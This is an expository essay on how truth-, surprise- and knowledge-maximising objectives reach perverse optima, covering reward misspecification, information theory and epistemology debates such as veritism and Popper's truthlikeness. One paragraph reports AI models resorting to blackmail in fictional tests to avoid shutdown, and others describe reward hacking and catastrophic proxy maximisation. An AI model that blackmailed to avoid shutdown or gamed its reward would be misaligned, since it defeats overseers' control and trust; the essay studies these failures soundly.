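# Perverse optima of truth- and knowledge-maximising objectives

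## What it means to reward truth or knowledge

A truth-maximising or knowledge-maximising objective is a rule that scores an agent by how many of its beliefs are true, how accurate they are, how well they predict what comes next, or how quickly they improve. The agent may be a person, an idealised reasoner in a philosopher's argument, or a computer program. Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) use such scores to say what makes one set of beliefs better than another, and machine-learning researchers use them to train programs that predict text or explore unfamiliar surroundings. Elon Musk has proposed truth-seeking as the goal that would make a very powerful AI safe for humanity.

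Each of these scores can be written down exactly, but the behaviour that scores highest is often one that nobody wanted. An agent that earns a point for every true belief can spend its life measuring the distances between grains of sand. An agent penalised for surprise can sit in a dark room, and one rewarded for surprise can watch television static.

### Objectives and their maxima

An objective is a quantity that designers build or train an agent to maximise or minimise. A perverse optimum is behaviour that scores best on an objective but defeats the designers' purpose in choosing that objective.

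*AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a robot that has to fill a cauldron and scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The rule works for the two outcomes its writer had in mind, but it leaves out other things the writer cares about, such as whether the workshop floods and, far more, whether somebody dies. If the robot could only choose between a full cauldron and an empty one, it would do what its owner wants. But if it can keep pouring, each extra bucket raises its expected score, because the cauldron becomes very slightly more likely to be full and that probability never quite reaches 1.

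*Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the pattern in symbols. A designer proposes a score U because it seems to be highest around some agreeable options X, but another option X′, which the designer never thought of, scores higher. According to the MIRI talk, intelligent people miss X′ partly because they tend to discard ridiculous or unattractive ideas before noticing them, while a program that searches for high values of U does not filter out ideas this way. The mistake may also stay hidden for a long time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a typical course for language models, in which high scores reflect real quality early in training but superficial features later. Economists and computer scientists know this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

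How bad the result can get depends on how capable the agent is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer prefers, from the proxy reward, which the agent actually maximises. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy earns much less true reward than an agent behaving at random. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there harmlessly, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world until the images scored well. In their model, safety requires either limits on the agent's capability or a proxy that carries an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. One can dispute how well the theorem's conditions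 describe the real world, but "keep average surprise low" is a very short instruction that contains almost no information about what anybody prefers.

### Five things one might measure

To reward truth or knowledge, a designer has to pick a number to stand for it. The crudest choice is a count of true beliefs, which ignores how confident the agent is and what the beliefs are about.

A finer score uses credences, which are degrees of belief given as probabilities. An agent that gave rain a credence of 0.9 on a day when it rained scores better than one that gave it 0.6. Forecasters usually use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real credence, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome.

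Prediction error is any measure of the gap between what an agent predicted and what it then observed. Researchers have tried rewarding low error, which seems to reward mastery, and high error, which seems to reward curiosity because an agent should have something to learn where it predicts badly. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes attempts to combine the two objectives because each has degenerate cases on its own. One of these attempts sets a surprise-minimising player against a surprise-maximising one.

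For a passive forecaster, low prediction error is more or less the same thing as accurate credences. The two can differ when a forecaster has some control over what it has to predict. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and proposes comparing models by perplexity, a measure of their average surprise at text. The developers choose the text during that training, but an agent that moves about partly chooses what it will have to predict next, and it can lower its error by choosing something easy to predict.

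The two remaining quantities reward improvement. Information gain is how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs about how the world works. Compression progress, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter description of what it has already observed. The two overlap a good deal, but compression progress counts the length of the agent's own model as part of the description, and information gain usually doesn't (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*).

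Researchers use these objectives in practice as well as in thought experiments. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 objectives for agents that explore without any outside task, including prediction error and estimates of information gain.

### Surprise, entropy and what there is to learn

The surprise of an observation x is the negative logarithm of the probability p(x) that the agent gave it beforehand:

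surprise(x) = −log₂ p(x)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An event the agent was certain of carries 0 bits, heads from a fair coin carries 1 bit, and an event with probability 1/256 carries 8. The surprise of a long sequence is the sum of the surprises at each step, given what came before. Psycholinguists call this quantity "surprisal". *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that a word's surprisal correlates with the time people take to read it.

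Entropy is the average surprise of a source to an observer who knows its probabilities:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. An observer who wrongly believes the second coin is fair experiences 1 bit of surprise at every toss. The mistake accounts for about 0.53 bits of this, which better beliefs can remove, but the other 0.47 bits would remain on average.

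That remainder is irreducible uncertainty: uncertainty that no amount of learning removes. For an agent that does not yet know which kind of source it faces, the split takes a standard form, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out in a survey of the field. Let Y be the next observation and Θ the unknown facts about the source. Then

H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ)

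The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that would be left if the agent knew Θ. The second, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing Θ. Suppose an agent has a coin with either two heads or two tails and considers each equally likely. The agent gives heads a probability of 1/2, as it would for a coin it knew to be fair, so its uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit in both cases. The whole bit is learnable for the trick coin, because one toss reveals which kind it is, but none of it is learnable for the fair coin. If the coin is instead either fair or two-headed, again with equal credence, the total uncertainty is about 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 is irreducible and 0.31 is learnable.

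*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that what an agent can learn depends on which data it may collect. For example, if a thermometer has an unknown constant error, more readings from it will never separate the error from the true temperature, but one reading from a second thermometer of known accuracy would.

Information gain compares the agent's credences in the various hypotheses s before and after it observes x:

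gain(x) = Σ p(s | x) log₂ [ p(s | x) / p(s) ]

Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the observation changes no credence, and it grows as the credences move. Some authors call it "Bayesian surprise", which is misleading because it can be tiny when surprise in the ordinary sense is large. *Novelty or Surprise?* gives an example in which an observer has only two models of the world and sees something equally improbable under both. The surprise is high, but the observer learns almost nothing because the observation does not favour either model.

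Bayes' theorem connects the two quantities. For any hypothesis s that the observation has not ruled out, it gives

−log₂ p(x) = log₂ [ p(s | x) / p(s) ] − log₂ p(x | s)

Averaging both sides over the agent's new credences does not change the left side, which does not contain s, and turns the first term on the right into the information gain. So surprise equals information gain plus a remainder, which is the average surprise x would still carry for someone who knew which hypothesis was true. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses this equation in a model of human emotional arousal. An agent rewarded for surprise is rewarded for both terms, though only the information gain relates to learning.

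### Three screens

An agent must choose one of three screens and watch it for 100 steps. At each step a screen shows a single symbol. The agent knows that the first screen is always blank, the second shows the tosses of a fair coin, and the third repeats a pattern of eight 0s and 1s. It doesn't know which pattern, and gives each of the 256 possibilities the same credence.

The blank screen never surprises the agent, and the agent learns nothing from it. Each outcome of a coin toss has probability 1/2, so each toss carries 1 bit of surprise and 100 tosses carry 100 bits, whatever the outcomes. The information gain from the tosses is 0, because the agent already knew everything about the coin that would help it predict them.

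On the third screen, the first symbol also has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit, but here the bit is informative because it rules out half of the 256 patterns. The second symbol rules out half of the remaining 128, and so on until the eighth leaves a single pattern. From the ninth step on, the agent predicts every symbol with certainty, so the remaining 92 steps carry no surprise.

| Screen | Total surprise | Information gain | Remainder |
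|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fair coin | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |
| Unknown 8-bit pattern | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits |

A surprise minimiser therefore watches the blank screen, a surprise maximiser watches the coin, and an agent that maximises information gain (a learner, for short) watches the pattern. Schmidhuber (2008) had already compared the first two cases in *Driven by Compression Progress*, where an agent that stays in the dark and an agent in front of white noise both have boring data because neither can make further compression progress.

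Over the first eight steps, the coin and the pattern each yield 8 bits of surprise, so a surprise maximiser has no reason to prefer one to the other. A designer who stopped the test there might find it at the pattern screen and mistake it for a learner. Its preference for the coin appears only from the ninth step, when the pattern yields no more surprise but the coin still yields 1 bit per toss.

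How much the agent learns also depends heavily on what it knows at the start. If it thought every bias of the coin equally likely, it would learn on average a little under 3 bits from the 100 tosses, in smaller and smaller amounts. A learner whose only hypothesis was "fair coin" would gain no information from the third screen, however long it watched. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) makes the general point that information gain depends on the models a learner can consider and doesn't measure how much information is objectively there.

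Whether the wrong objective does harm also depends on the options available to the agent. In Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources and crafts tools, Keller and colleagues found that plain prediction error did very well, and they suspect that a rich environment makes a simple objective good enough. The table is consistent with that. A surprise maximiser goes wrong when it can reach a lasting source of noise that gives more reward than the alternatives. The learner has only passed a test with three options, and an agent that could build its own screens would have many more.

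### A bad objective and a badly instilled one

An agent that stares at the coin is doing exactly what it is rewarded for. Other agents misbehave even though the reward was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. Training rewarded only visits in that order, but the agent learnt to follow an expert bot, which worked as long as the bot's order was correct. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

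Goal misspecification, or a failure of outer alignment, is a fault in the reward. In goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment, the agent learns a wrong goal from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that either is enough to produce a dangerous agent. One can tell them apart by how the bad behaviour scores on the stated objective. The coin-watcher gets the highest score available, which points to misspecification, while the sphere-visitor gets a negative score, which points to misgeneralisation.

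Diagnosis is harder with large language models, because their training mixes many rewards and many kinds of data. Some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked whether something in the training had rewarded such conduct. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the scenarios had the model acting on its own with software tools. Better safety data reduced the behaviour. Later reinforcement learning should have brought it back if the rewards had been at fault, but it did not. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes treating the whole gap between the true objective and the training signal as one problem of generalisation. That may well suit a developer, who cares more about whether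 the finished system behaves well than about which stage caused a failure.

For a score with an exact formula, though, the two faults are clearly distinct. Hoarding trivial truths, hiding in the dark and watching static come from flaws in the objective, which are the main subject from here on. Finding such flaws doesn't require a trained system; arithmetic was enough for the three screens. But arithmetic establishes only which behaviour scores best. A program trained on prediction error may never encounter a source of noise, or may have learnt a habit that merely correlated with prediction error during training.

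## Counting true beliefs: the trivial-truths argument

The simplest truth objective is for the agent to hold as many true beliefs as possible. Epistemologists have often described the goal of inquiry in nearly these terms. Treanor (2019), in *Perspectivalism about knowledge and error*, quotes Alvin Goldman, who in 1980 suggested the aim of believing "as much truth as possible" while avoiding error, and Ernest Sosa, who in 1985 described an intellectual virtue as a quality that helps maximise a person's surplus of truth over error. Goldman and Sosa were describing good thinking, not writing instructions for a machine. Taken as a literal objective, maximising the number of true beliefs has several perverse optima, and the agent can reach some of them without finding anything out.

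### What the count rewards

If only true beliefs affect the score, the agent should believe everything. Except in vague cases, either a proposition or its negation is true, so an agent that believes both is guaranteed one true belief from every pair. For example, it would believe both that there is life on Mars and that there isn't.

The score therefore has to penalise false beliefs, and someone has to decide how heavily. Wayne Riggs illustrated this choice in 2003 with two widget inspectors, an example Treanor discusses at length in *The Proper Work of the Intellect*. In one year, Mr. Nervous passed one working widget and no defective ones, while Ms. Careless passed 90,000 working widgets and 10,000 defective ones. If each defective widget cancels the credit for w working ones, Careless scores 90,000 − 10,000w and Nervous scores 1, so Careless scores higher when w is below about 9. The goals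 of believing truths and avoiding errors don't determine what w should be.

A penalty for false beliefs also makes trivial truths more attractive, because they carry little risk of error as well as taking little effort. A new theory of dark matter may take years of work and turn out to be false, whereas working out that 17 + 26 = 43 takes a second and carries almost no risk. A telephone directory supplies thousands of facts that somebody else has already collected. Sand can supply even more, since a thousand grains have 499,500 distances between them, one for each pair, and another grain would add a thousand more. An agent that has recorded the position of every grain can calculate all of these distances without measuring anything else.

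A bare count also ignores how the agent came by its beliefs. Sosa, in *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, imagines Big Brother brainwashing people into believing the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and supposes that every entry is true. Sosa denies that this would be wholly good, even from the standpoint of knowledge alone. A machine scored on the number of true beliefs humans hold would have a strong incentive to do it.

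### Padding

Collecting truths about sand requires some measuring, but an easier method needs only one known truth. Suppose an agent knows that Paris is in France, and call this truth p. In ordinary logic, "p or q" is true whenever at least one of its halves is true, so p guarantees "p or q" whatever q is. The agent can therefore add "Paris is in France or the Moon is made of cheese" to its true beliefs, and it can do the same with any other sentence in the second half. With n spare sentences, it can join p to any non-empty selection of them, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 new truths. Ten spare sentences yield 1,023, and thirty yield more than a billion.

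An agent learns nothing by adding these disjunctions to its beliefs. If it is certain of p, it already gives "p or q" a credence of 1, so coming to believe the disjunction brings no surprise and no information gain. The disjunction is also less informative than p, since someone who knew only that Paris is in France or the Moon is made of cheese would know less than someone who knew that Paris is in France. In a 1993 passage that Treanor quotes, Philip Kitcher listed such disjunctions among the truths that interest nobody.

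An obvious repair is to give no credit for a belief that follows from beliefs the agent already has. The agent can then no longer pad its total with trivial consequences, but it still gets credit for memorising the telephone directory, because one subscriber's number doesn't follow from another's. The repair also rules out credit for most of mathematics, since a mathematician who accepts the axioms would get none for proving a theorem.

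The repaired count even depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Consider three truths about ice, which Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, takes from Gottlob Frege for a related purpose:

- Ice is less dense than water.
- Anything less dense than water floats on it.
- Ice floats on water.

An agent that learns them in this order scores 2, because the last follows from the other two. If it learns that ice floats before it learns the general law, it scores 3, because the law doesn't follow from two facts about ice. Counting the smallest set of beliefs from which all the others follow would remove this dependence on order, but the count would always be 1, because any finite set of beliefs can be joined with "and" into one long belief.

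The count can also be too high. On some theories of the mind, a person who believes something also believes endlessly many of its consequences. Such an agent would have infinitely many true beliefs as soon as it learnt a fact about Paris, and no later discovery would raise its score.

### The argument against truth as the only goal

Philosophers came to telephone directories and sand through a different question, which is whether truth is the only thing that makes a belief good as a belief. Those who say that it is hold a view called veritism: only true beliefs have basic epistemic value, meaning value from the standpoint of knowledge that doesn't derive from any other value of that kind. The trivial-truths argument is an objection to it. Hu (2016), in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, lays out the version by Michael DePaul in numbered steps. In terms of the goal of inquiry,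 it runs:

1. If truth is the only goal of inquiry, any two sets of equally many true beliefs are equally good.
2. Some sets of equally many true beliefs are not equally good.
3. So truth is not the only goal of inquiry.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. In 2001, DePaul supported the second premise by asking the reader to take a large set of beliefs, made up of a well-established scientific theory and all the evidence for it, and compare it with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and the reader's own passing thoughts. DePaul expected most people to find the scientific set better, even from a purely epistemic point of view. The example is well chosen because people seldom make mistakes about simple sums or their own passing thoughts, so greater safety from error isn't what makes the scientific set better.

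*Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor 2012) quotes William Alston and Susan Haack, who drew somewhat different lessons from such cases. Alston remarked that if multiplying truths were our only cognitive goal, we could do nothing better than memorise telephone directories, so he restricted the goal to truths about matters that are of interest or importance to us. Haack split the goal into truth and a second component, interest or importance. She observed that the two can conflict because truths are much easier to get if one doesn't mind their being trivial, a remark that comes close to describing a maximiser.

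The sand example comes from Sosa's 2001 essay "For the Love of Truth?". In a passage Treanor quotes, a patient in a dentist's waiting room finds all the magazines taken, and Sosa asks whether the patient is rationally bound to pick up the telephone book in pursuit of truth. Sosa also offers a duller example, a randomly selected cubic foot of the Sahara, which holds many facts about how many millimetres one grain lies from another and in what direction. Dennis Whitcomb later used the number of grains on the nearest beach instead. The telephone book example also has many versions. In *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, Grimm (2008) declines to spend an evening memorising the one for Topeka, Kansas.

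Some philosophers deny the second premise. Hu cites Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch, who hold that apparently trivial truths are worth believing from a purely epistemic point of view. Others deny the first premise. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Stephen Grimm pointed out in 2013 that "only true beliefs are valuable" doesn't imply "all true beliefs are equally valuable", just as "only humans can philosophise" doesn't imply that all humans do it equally well. They proposed valuing a true belief according to how much people want an answer to the question it settles. Critics say this gives up the claim that true belief as such is what matters, a complaint Dunn examines in *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (2023).

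Weighting truths in this way may save veritism as a theory of value, but a maximiser could still exploit it. Sass notes in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance* that if a trivial truth has even a little value, and values add up in the usual way, enough trivial truths are together worth more than one much more interesting truth. Suppose a designer awards a million points for a great theory and one point for a padded disjunction. Twenty spare sentences are enough to produce 1,048,575 disjunctions, which together score more than the theory. To prevent this, the designer has to give trivial truths no value or limit how much they can contribute in total.

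### Sentences are not units of truth

Treanor objects to the words "equally many" in the argument. *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* describes an inquirer facing two doors. One hides the distance between two grains of sand, and the other hides the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. The inquirer would surely open the second door. People usually infer that she must want something besides truth, since there is one truth behind each door.

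Treanor then puts "Affan has a daughter" behind one door and "Affan has a daughter and a son" behind the other. The inquirer would again prefer the second, but nobody would conclude that she cares about anything except truth. The longer sentence contains more truth, in the sense that a person who knows it knows more, although it is no truer than the shorter one.

A natural objection is that this example unfairly combines two truths in one sentence. Treanor agrees that it combines them, but replies that the original example does the same thing less visibly. If stars form from collapsing clouds of molecular hydrogen, then stars form, they form from clouds, and the clouds consist of molecular hydrogen. Even the sentence about sand implies that the first object is a grain, that the second is too, and that a certain distance separates them. That makes three truths, or five if one adds that each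 grain exists. A sentence's grammar doesn't show how many truths it contains. "Affan has a daughter" looks simple, but it can be rewritten as "Affan has a child, and that child is female". Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by passing the bottle round and counting the swigs.

If we tried to count truths by breaking every sentence down into atomic truths, each containing exactly one unit, it is hard to see where we would stop. In *Atoms and Knowledge*, Treanor starts from "I am wearing a blue jacket" and moves through "I am wearing a jacket" and "I am wearing something" to "Something stands in some spatiotemporal relation to something else". Each sentence contains less truth than the one before. *The Proper Work of the Intellect* gives a shorter example. If "It is raining" were exactly one truth, then "There is precipitation now", which tells us less about the world, would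 have to be less than one.

These examples undermine the first premise. If two sets with the same number of true beliefs can contain different amounts of truth, an inquirer who wants only truth needn't treat them as equal. Treanor compares this to gold miners, who prefer nuggets to dust and large veins to nuggets, though all of these are equally gold. Their preference doesn't show that they want something other than gold.

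The objection is strong, but, as Treanor says, it removes a reason for the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. The examples also do not prove that the truth about stars is larger than the truth about sand. The sentences about Affan's children are easy to compare because one contains everything in the other and something more. Neither the star sentence nor the sand sentence contains the other, so comparing them requires another method.

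### Infinitely many unknown truths

*The Measure of Knowledge* goes further and argues that counting can't measure knowledge even in principle. Its argument starts with ignorance and the fact that there are infinitely many truths, even in arithmetic alone. Suppose a child of ten knows some finite number of them and learns a hundred million more by the age of forty. Removing finitely many items from an infinite set doesn't change its size, so the adult is ignorant of exactly as many truths as the child was. But the adult is plainly less ignorant, so Treanor concludes that a person's ignorance can't be measured by the number of truths they don't know.

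The same reasoning applies to knowledge if one imagines a person's "epistemic complement", a being who knows exactly the truths that the person doesn't. The child's complement knows more than the adult's, but both complements know the same number of truths. Using the fraction of all truths that a person knows doesn't help, because that fraction is either undefined or stays at zero however much the person learns.

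Treanor argues that counting fails not only for complements but also for people, who each have a finite number of beliefs. He describes two men with extraordinary memories. Smith travels the world and comes to know everything in a thirty-volume encyclopaedia. Jones has spent his whole life in a small windowless room with nothing but a crude tape measure, which he repeatedly pulls out, reading off the length and remembering the result. Whenever Smith learns something about galaxies or photosynthesis, Jones learns the result of another pull, and he works fast enough to match Smith one for one even if the truths are atomic. Treanor holds that Jones remains almost wholly ignorant and that Smith clearly knows more.

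*Perspectivalism about knowledge and error* describes a similar pair. Charlie knows the history and layout of Edinburgh. Zachary knows equally many truths about the city, such as that it isn't the number 5 and wouldn't fit on the head of a pin, but nothing he knows rules out that Edinburgh is the Andromeda Galaxy.

The argument from infinity and the story of Smith and Jones differ in strength. The argument from infinity assumes only that there are infinitely many truths and that people can become less ignorant, both of which are hard to deny. It rules out any objective of the form "leave as few truths unknown as possible". It doesn't apply to an agent that compares its own finite totals of true beliefs, since a billion is still more than a million.

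The case against finite totals rests on the judgement that Smith knows *more* than Jones. A follower of DePaul could reject only that word and say that Jones knows just as much as Smith, but about things that matter far less. Both sides agree that Smith is better off, but disagree about whether to call the difference one of amount or importance. No example of this kind can settle the disagreement, because both descriptions fit it equally well.

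The immediate problem for an agent's designer is that the target is ill-defined until they choose a unit. They could stipulate one, for instance by counting the distinct true sentences a program has stored in some fixed language. The score is then definite, but it depends on the language. German football reporters have a single word, *Anschlusstreffer*, for a goal that brings a team within one of its opponent. An English speaker might need two sentences to say the same thing, and would score double for them. An agent with limited memory would also score highest by storing the shortest true sentences it could find.

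### Hu's defence of the argument

In a reply to *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Hu argues that the objection about sentences fails because veritism is about beliefs, and how many beliefs a person has is a psychological question. Somebody can believe that two grains are a certain distance apart without believing everything that this implies. So two people may well have equal numbers of true beliefs, which is all that DePaul's comparison requires.

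This works only if a person has a definite number of beliefs, which Treanor had already questioned, drawing on Michael Williams. Williams believes that his dog is in the garden and wonders whether he also believes that it is not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia. He compares counting beliefs to counting the drops of water in a bucket.

Hu's other argument is better, because it doesn't depend on an exact count. Hu compares a set containing every true belief about how many commas there are on each page of every book published since 1990 with a set containing only the belief that oxygen is necessary for combustion. Hu cites a figure of more than 2.2 million books up to 2013. At 200 pages each, that would be 440 million beliefs about commas. Even if the belief about oxygen contains many others, it can hardly contain that many, yet Hu finds it epistemically more valuable than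 all the beliefs about commas.

Treanor can answer that fewer truths may still amount to more truth, but this is harder to accept in the comma example than in the tape measure example, because it now implies that one fact about oxygen is a larger quantity of truth than 440 million facts about punctuation. In a footnote, Hu asks what "containing" truth could mean. If a proposition contains everything it entails, then every proposition contains infinitely many truths, for the same reason that padding is possible. If containing means something else and nobody can determine how much truth a proposition contains, veritists have no right to say that the fact about oxygen contains more. If somebody can determine it, veritists should provide the theory that explains how.

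I think that demand is fair. The comparison with gold is persuasive largely because anyone can weigh gold. Treanor suggests measuring truth by the similarity between the world and a person's picture of it, but says this similarity is not well understood. Treanor also concedes that importance has to enter somewhere, either in deciding how much a given amount of truth is worth or in deciding how much truth there is.

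## Measuring how much truth a belief contains

One true belief can contain much more information than another, so the natural way to improve on simply counting true beliefs is to weight each one by its content. Philosophers usually define a claim's content by the possibilities it rules out. Suppose the only questions about the weather are whether it is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which makes eight possibilities. "It is hot" rules out four of them, "it is hot and rainy" rules out six, and "it is hot, rainy and windy" rules out seven.

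Padding no longer raises the score, because a padded disjunction rules out nothing that its known half hasn't already ruled out. The order of learning no longer matters either, because the three truths about ice together rule out the same possibilities in any order. But knowing mathematics still adds nothing to the score. It is true in every possibility that 7 + 5 = 12, so knowing it rules out none.

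### Content against probability

Comparing claims that rule out different possibilities requires a weight for each possibility. Let M(A) be the share of the total weight that belongs to the possibilities in which A is true. The content of A is then

Cont(A) = 1 − M(A)

If the eight kinds of weather have equal weights, "it is hot" has a content of 1/2 and the full description has a content of 7/8. A contradiction is true in none of the eight, so its content is 1, the maximum, and an agent that maximises content alone should therefore believe one.

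An agent that only wants to avoid error has the opposite problem. A claim that rules out everything another claim does, and more, has more content but is at best equally likely to be true. The agent's safest policy is therefore to believe only what it is already certain of. The philosopher of science Karl Popper accepted this conflict and favoured content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains, he thought that science should look for bold theories and that the search for probable ones was misguided.

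Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, proposed a compromise in the book *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, gives a later version, in which the expected value of accepting an answer A is a weighted average of its probability and its content:

αQ(A) + (1 − α)Cont(A)

Here Q(A) is the agent's credence in A, and α is the weight it gives to avoiding error. Dividing by α and dropping a constant leaves a simpler score that ranks the answers in the same order:

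Q(A) − qM(A), where q = (1 − α)/α

Levi calls q the agent's degree of boldness and keeps it between 0 and 1, so that no false answer is worth more than a true one. Because Q and M both add up over the possibilities, the agent can consider these one at a time. It rejects a possibility x when its probability, Q(x), is less than qM(x), its content share multiplied by boldness, and accepts that one of the remaining possibilities is true. Q and M have to be different measures, because if M were also the agent's credence, Q(x) could never fall below qQ(x), and the agent would never accept anything new.

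Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, gives an example with a liquid that will turn red, white or blue after a chemical reaction. The agent's credences are 0.9 for red, 0.09 for white and 0.01 for blue, and each colour has a content share of 1/3. Olsson works out the result for a boldness of 0.2 and of 0.3, and the top row of this table adds a more timid agent:

| Boldness | Rejects a colour if its probability is below | Accepts |
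|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.007 | Nothing new |
| 0.2 | 0.067 | Red or white |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Red |

The accepted answer changes from "red or white" to "red" at a boldness of 0.27. All three agents have the same evidence and credences, and no fact about the liquid makes one degree of boldness correct. Seidenfeld points out in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that what an agent accepts under the rule depends on its cognitive values as well as its credences. At the maximum boldness of 1, an agent with credences of 0.34 for red and 0.33 for each of the other two would accept red, even though it thinks red is probably wrong.

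The content shares are also a choice, and Levi allows them to reflect simplicity, explanatory power or even a political agenda. If white had a share of 0.2 instead of a third, the threshold for rejecting it at a boldness of 0.3 would drop to 0.06, and it would survive.

What the agent accepts also depends on the question it asks. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets. If the agent asks which ticket will win, every ticket has a probability and a content share of one in a million, so it can't reject any of them and suspends judgement. If it asks only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two possibilities with content shares of 1/2, and at a boldness of 0.3 it rejects anything less probable than 0.15. It therefore accepts that ticket 1 will lose. It can then ask the same about ticket 2, and so on. Olsson (2006) observes in *Levi and the Lottery* that this procedure never ends in contradiction,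 because each ticket the agent excludes makes the others more likely to win. Under a rule that requires a probability of at least 0.99 for acceptance, the agent stops when 99 tickets are left.

Olsson is right that there is no contradiction, but the result is still bad for a maximiser. Under Levi's rule with a boldness of 0.3, the agent stops when six tickets are left. It is then certain that one of those six will win, though the chance of that is six in a million. At every step it chose the answer with the best expected score, given what it had already accepted. A designer who adopts the rule has to control which questions the agent asks, and in what order.

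An agent could avoid all this by keeping its credences and never accepting anything outright. In *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, Horowitz considers whether people who weigh truth and error differently may reasonably hold different credences on the same evidence, say 0.7 and 0.6 that the Democrat will win an election. Several philosophers find this plausible, but Horowitz argues that it doesn't follow on the usual theory, which uses strictly proper scoring rules, because under every such rule an agent expects its own credences to score best.

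Boldness then no longer matters, but the most common of these rules doesn't measure how close a false belief is to the truth. The solar system has eight planets, and someone who is certain that it has nine gets the same score as someone who is certain that it has nine billion. Levi's rule also treats these two errors alike if their content is the same.

### Popper's definition and its refutation

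Popper needed a way to compare false theories. If all scientific theories so far are probably false, science can make progress only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Kepler's elliptical orbits, for example, seem closer to the truth than Copernicus's circles, although neither is exactly right.

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper divided the logical consequences of a theory into the true ones, its truth content, and the false ones, its falsity content. He counted theory A as closer to the truth than theory B if A keeps all of B's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either adds a true one or drops a false one. The definition works sensibly for true theories, which have no false consequences, because the more such a theory entails, the closer it is to the whole truth.

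But the definition can never rank one false theory above another. Pavel Tichý and David Miller proved this independently in 1974. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short version of the proof, which starts with two false theories, A and B.

Suppose A entails some truth a that B does not. Since A is false, it also entails some falsehood f, and therefore "a and f", which is false. B doesn't entail "a and f", because it would then entail a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, as well as the true one. For example, if someone who believes there are nine planets learns that the Earth has one moon, their beliefs gain the false consequence "there are nine planets and the Earth has one moon".

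Now suppose that B entails some falsehood g that A does not. A still entails some falsehood f. In standard logic, "if f then g" is true because f is false. B entails this conditional because B entails g. A doesn't, because A entails f, and if it also entailed the conditional, it would entail g. So A lacks a true consequence that B has. By this measure, a person who believes that there are nine planets and that the Moon is made of cheese can't improve by giving up the belief about the Moon, since that means losing the truth "if there are nine planets, the Moon is made of cheese".

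Popper was tempted to compare theories by truth content alone, ignoring falsity content. This makes it possible to rank false theories, but absurdly, adding anything to a false theory then brings it closer to the truth. For example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" counts as closer than "there are nine planets". Philosophers call this the child's play objection. A maximiser of truth content would go further and believe a contradiction. A contradiction entails every sentence, so its truth content is the whole truth, and it ties for the highest score.

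The consequences that cause the trouble in the proof are artificial, like the padding that inflated the count of true beliefs, so many later definitions restrict which consequences matter. Some compare only the axioms of two theories, others limit how complex a consequence may be, and others use a stricter logic, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025). Philosophers are still working on the problem. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) starts by observing that two rejected theories can differ greatly in "the accuracy and importance" of the consequences they retain. This comparison relies on importance, which a measure of truth was supposed to replace.

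### Miller's weather

Tichý proposed dropping consequences and measuring how much a description resembles the facts. In the simplest case, this means counting its errors. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy, windy" makes one error, "cold, dry, windy" makes two, and "cold, dry, still" makes three. Most people would rank the three descriptions in the same order.

Miller's objection is that the order depends on the vocabulary. Define two new words:

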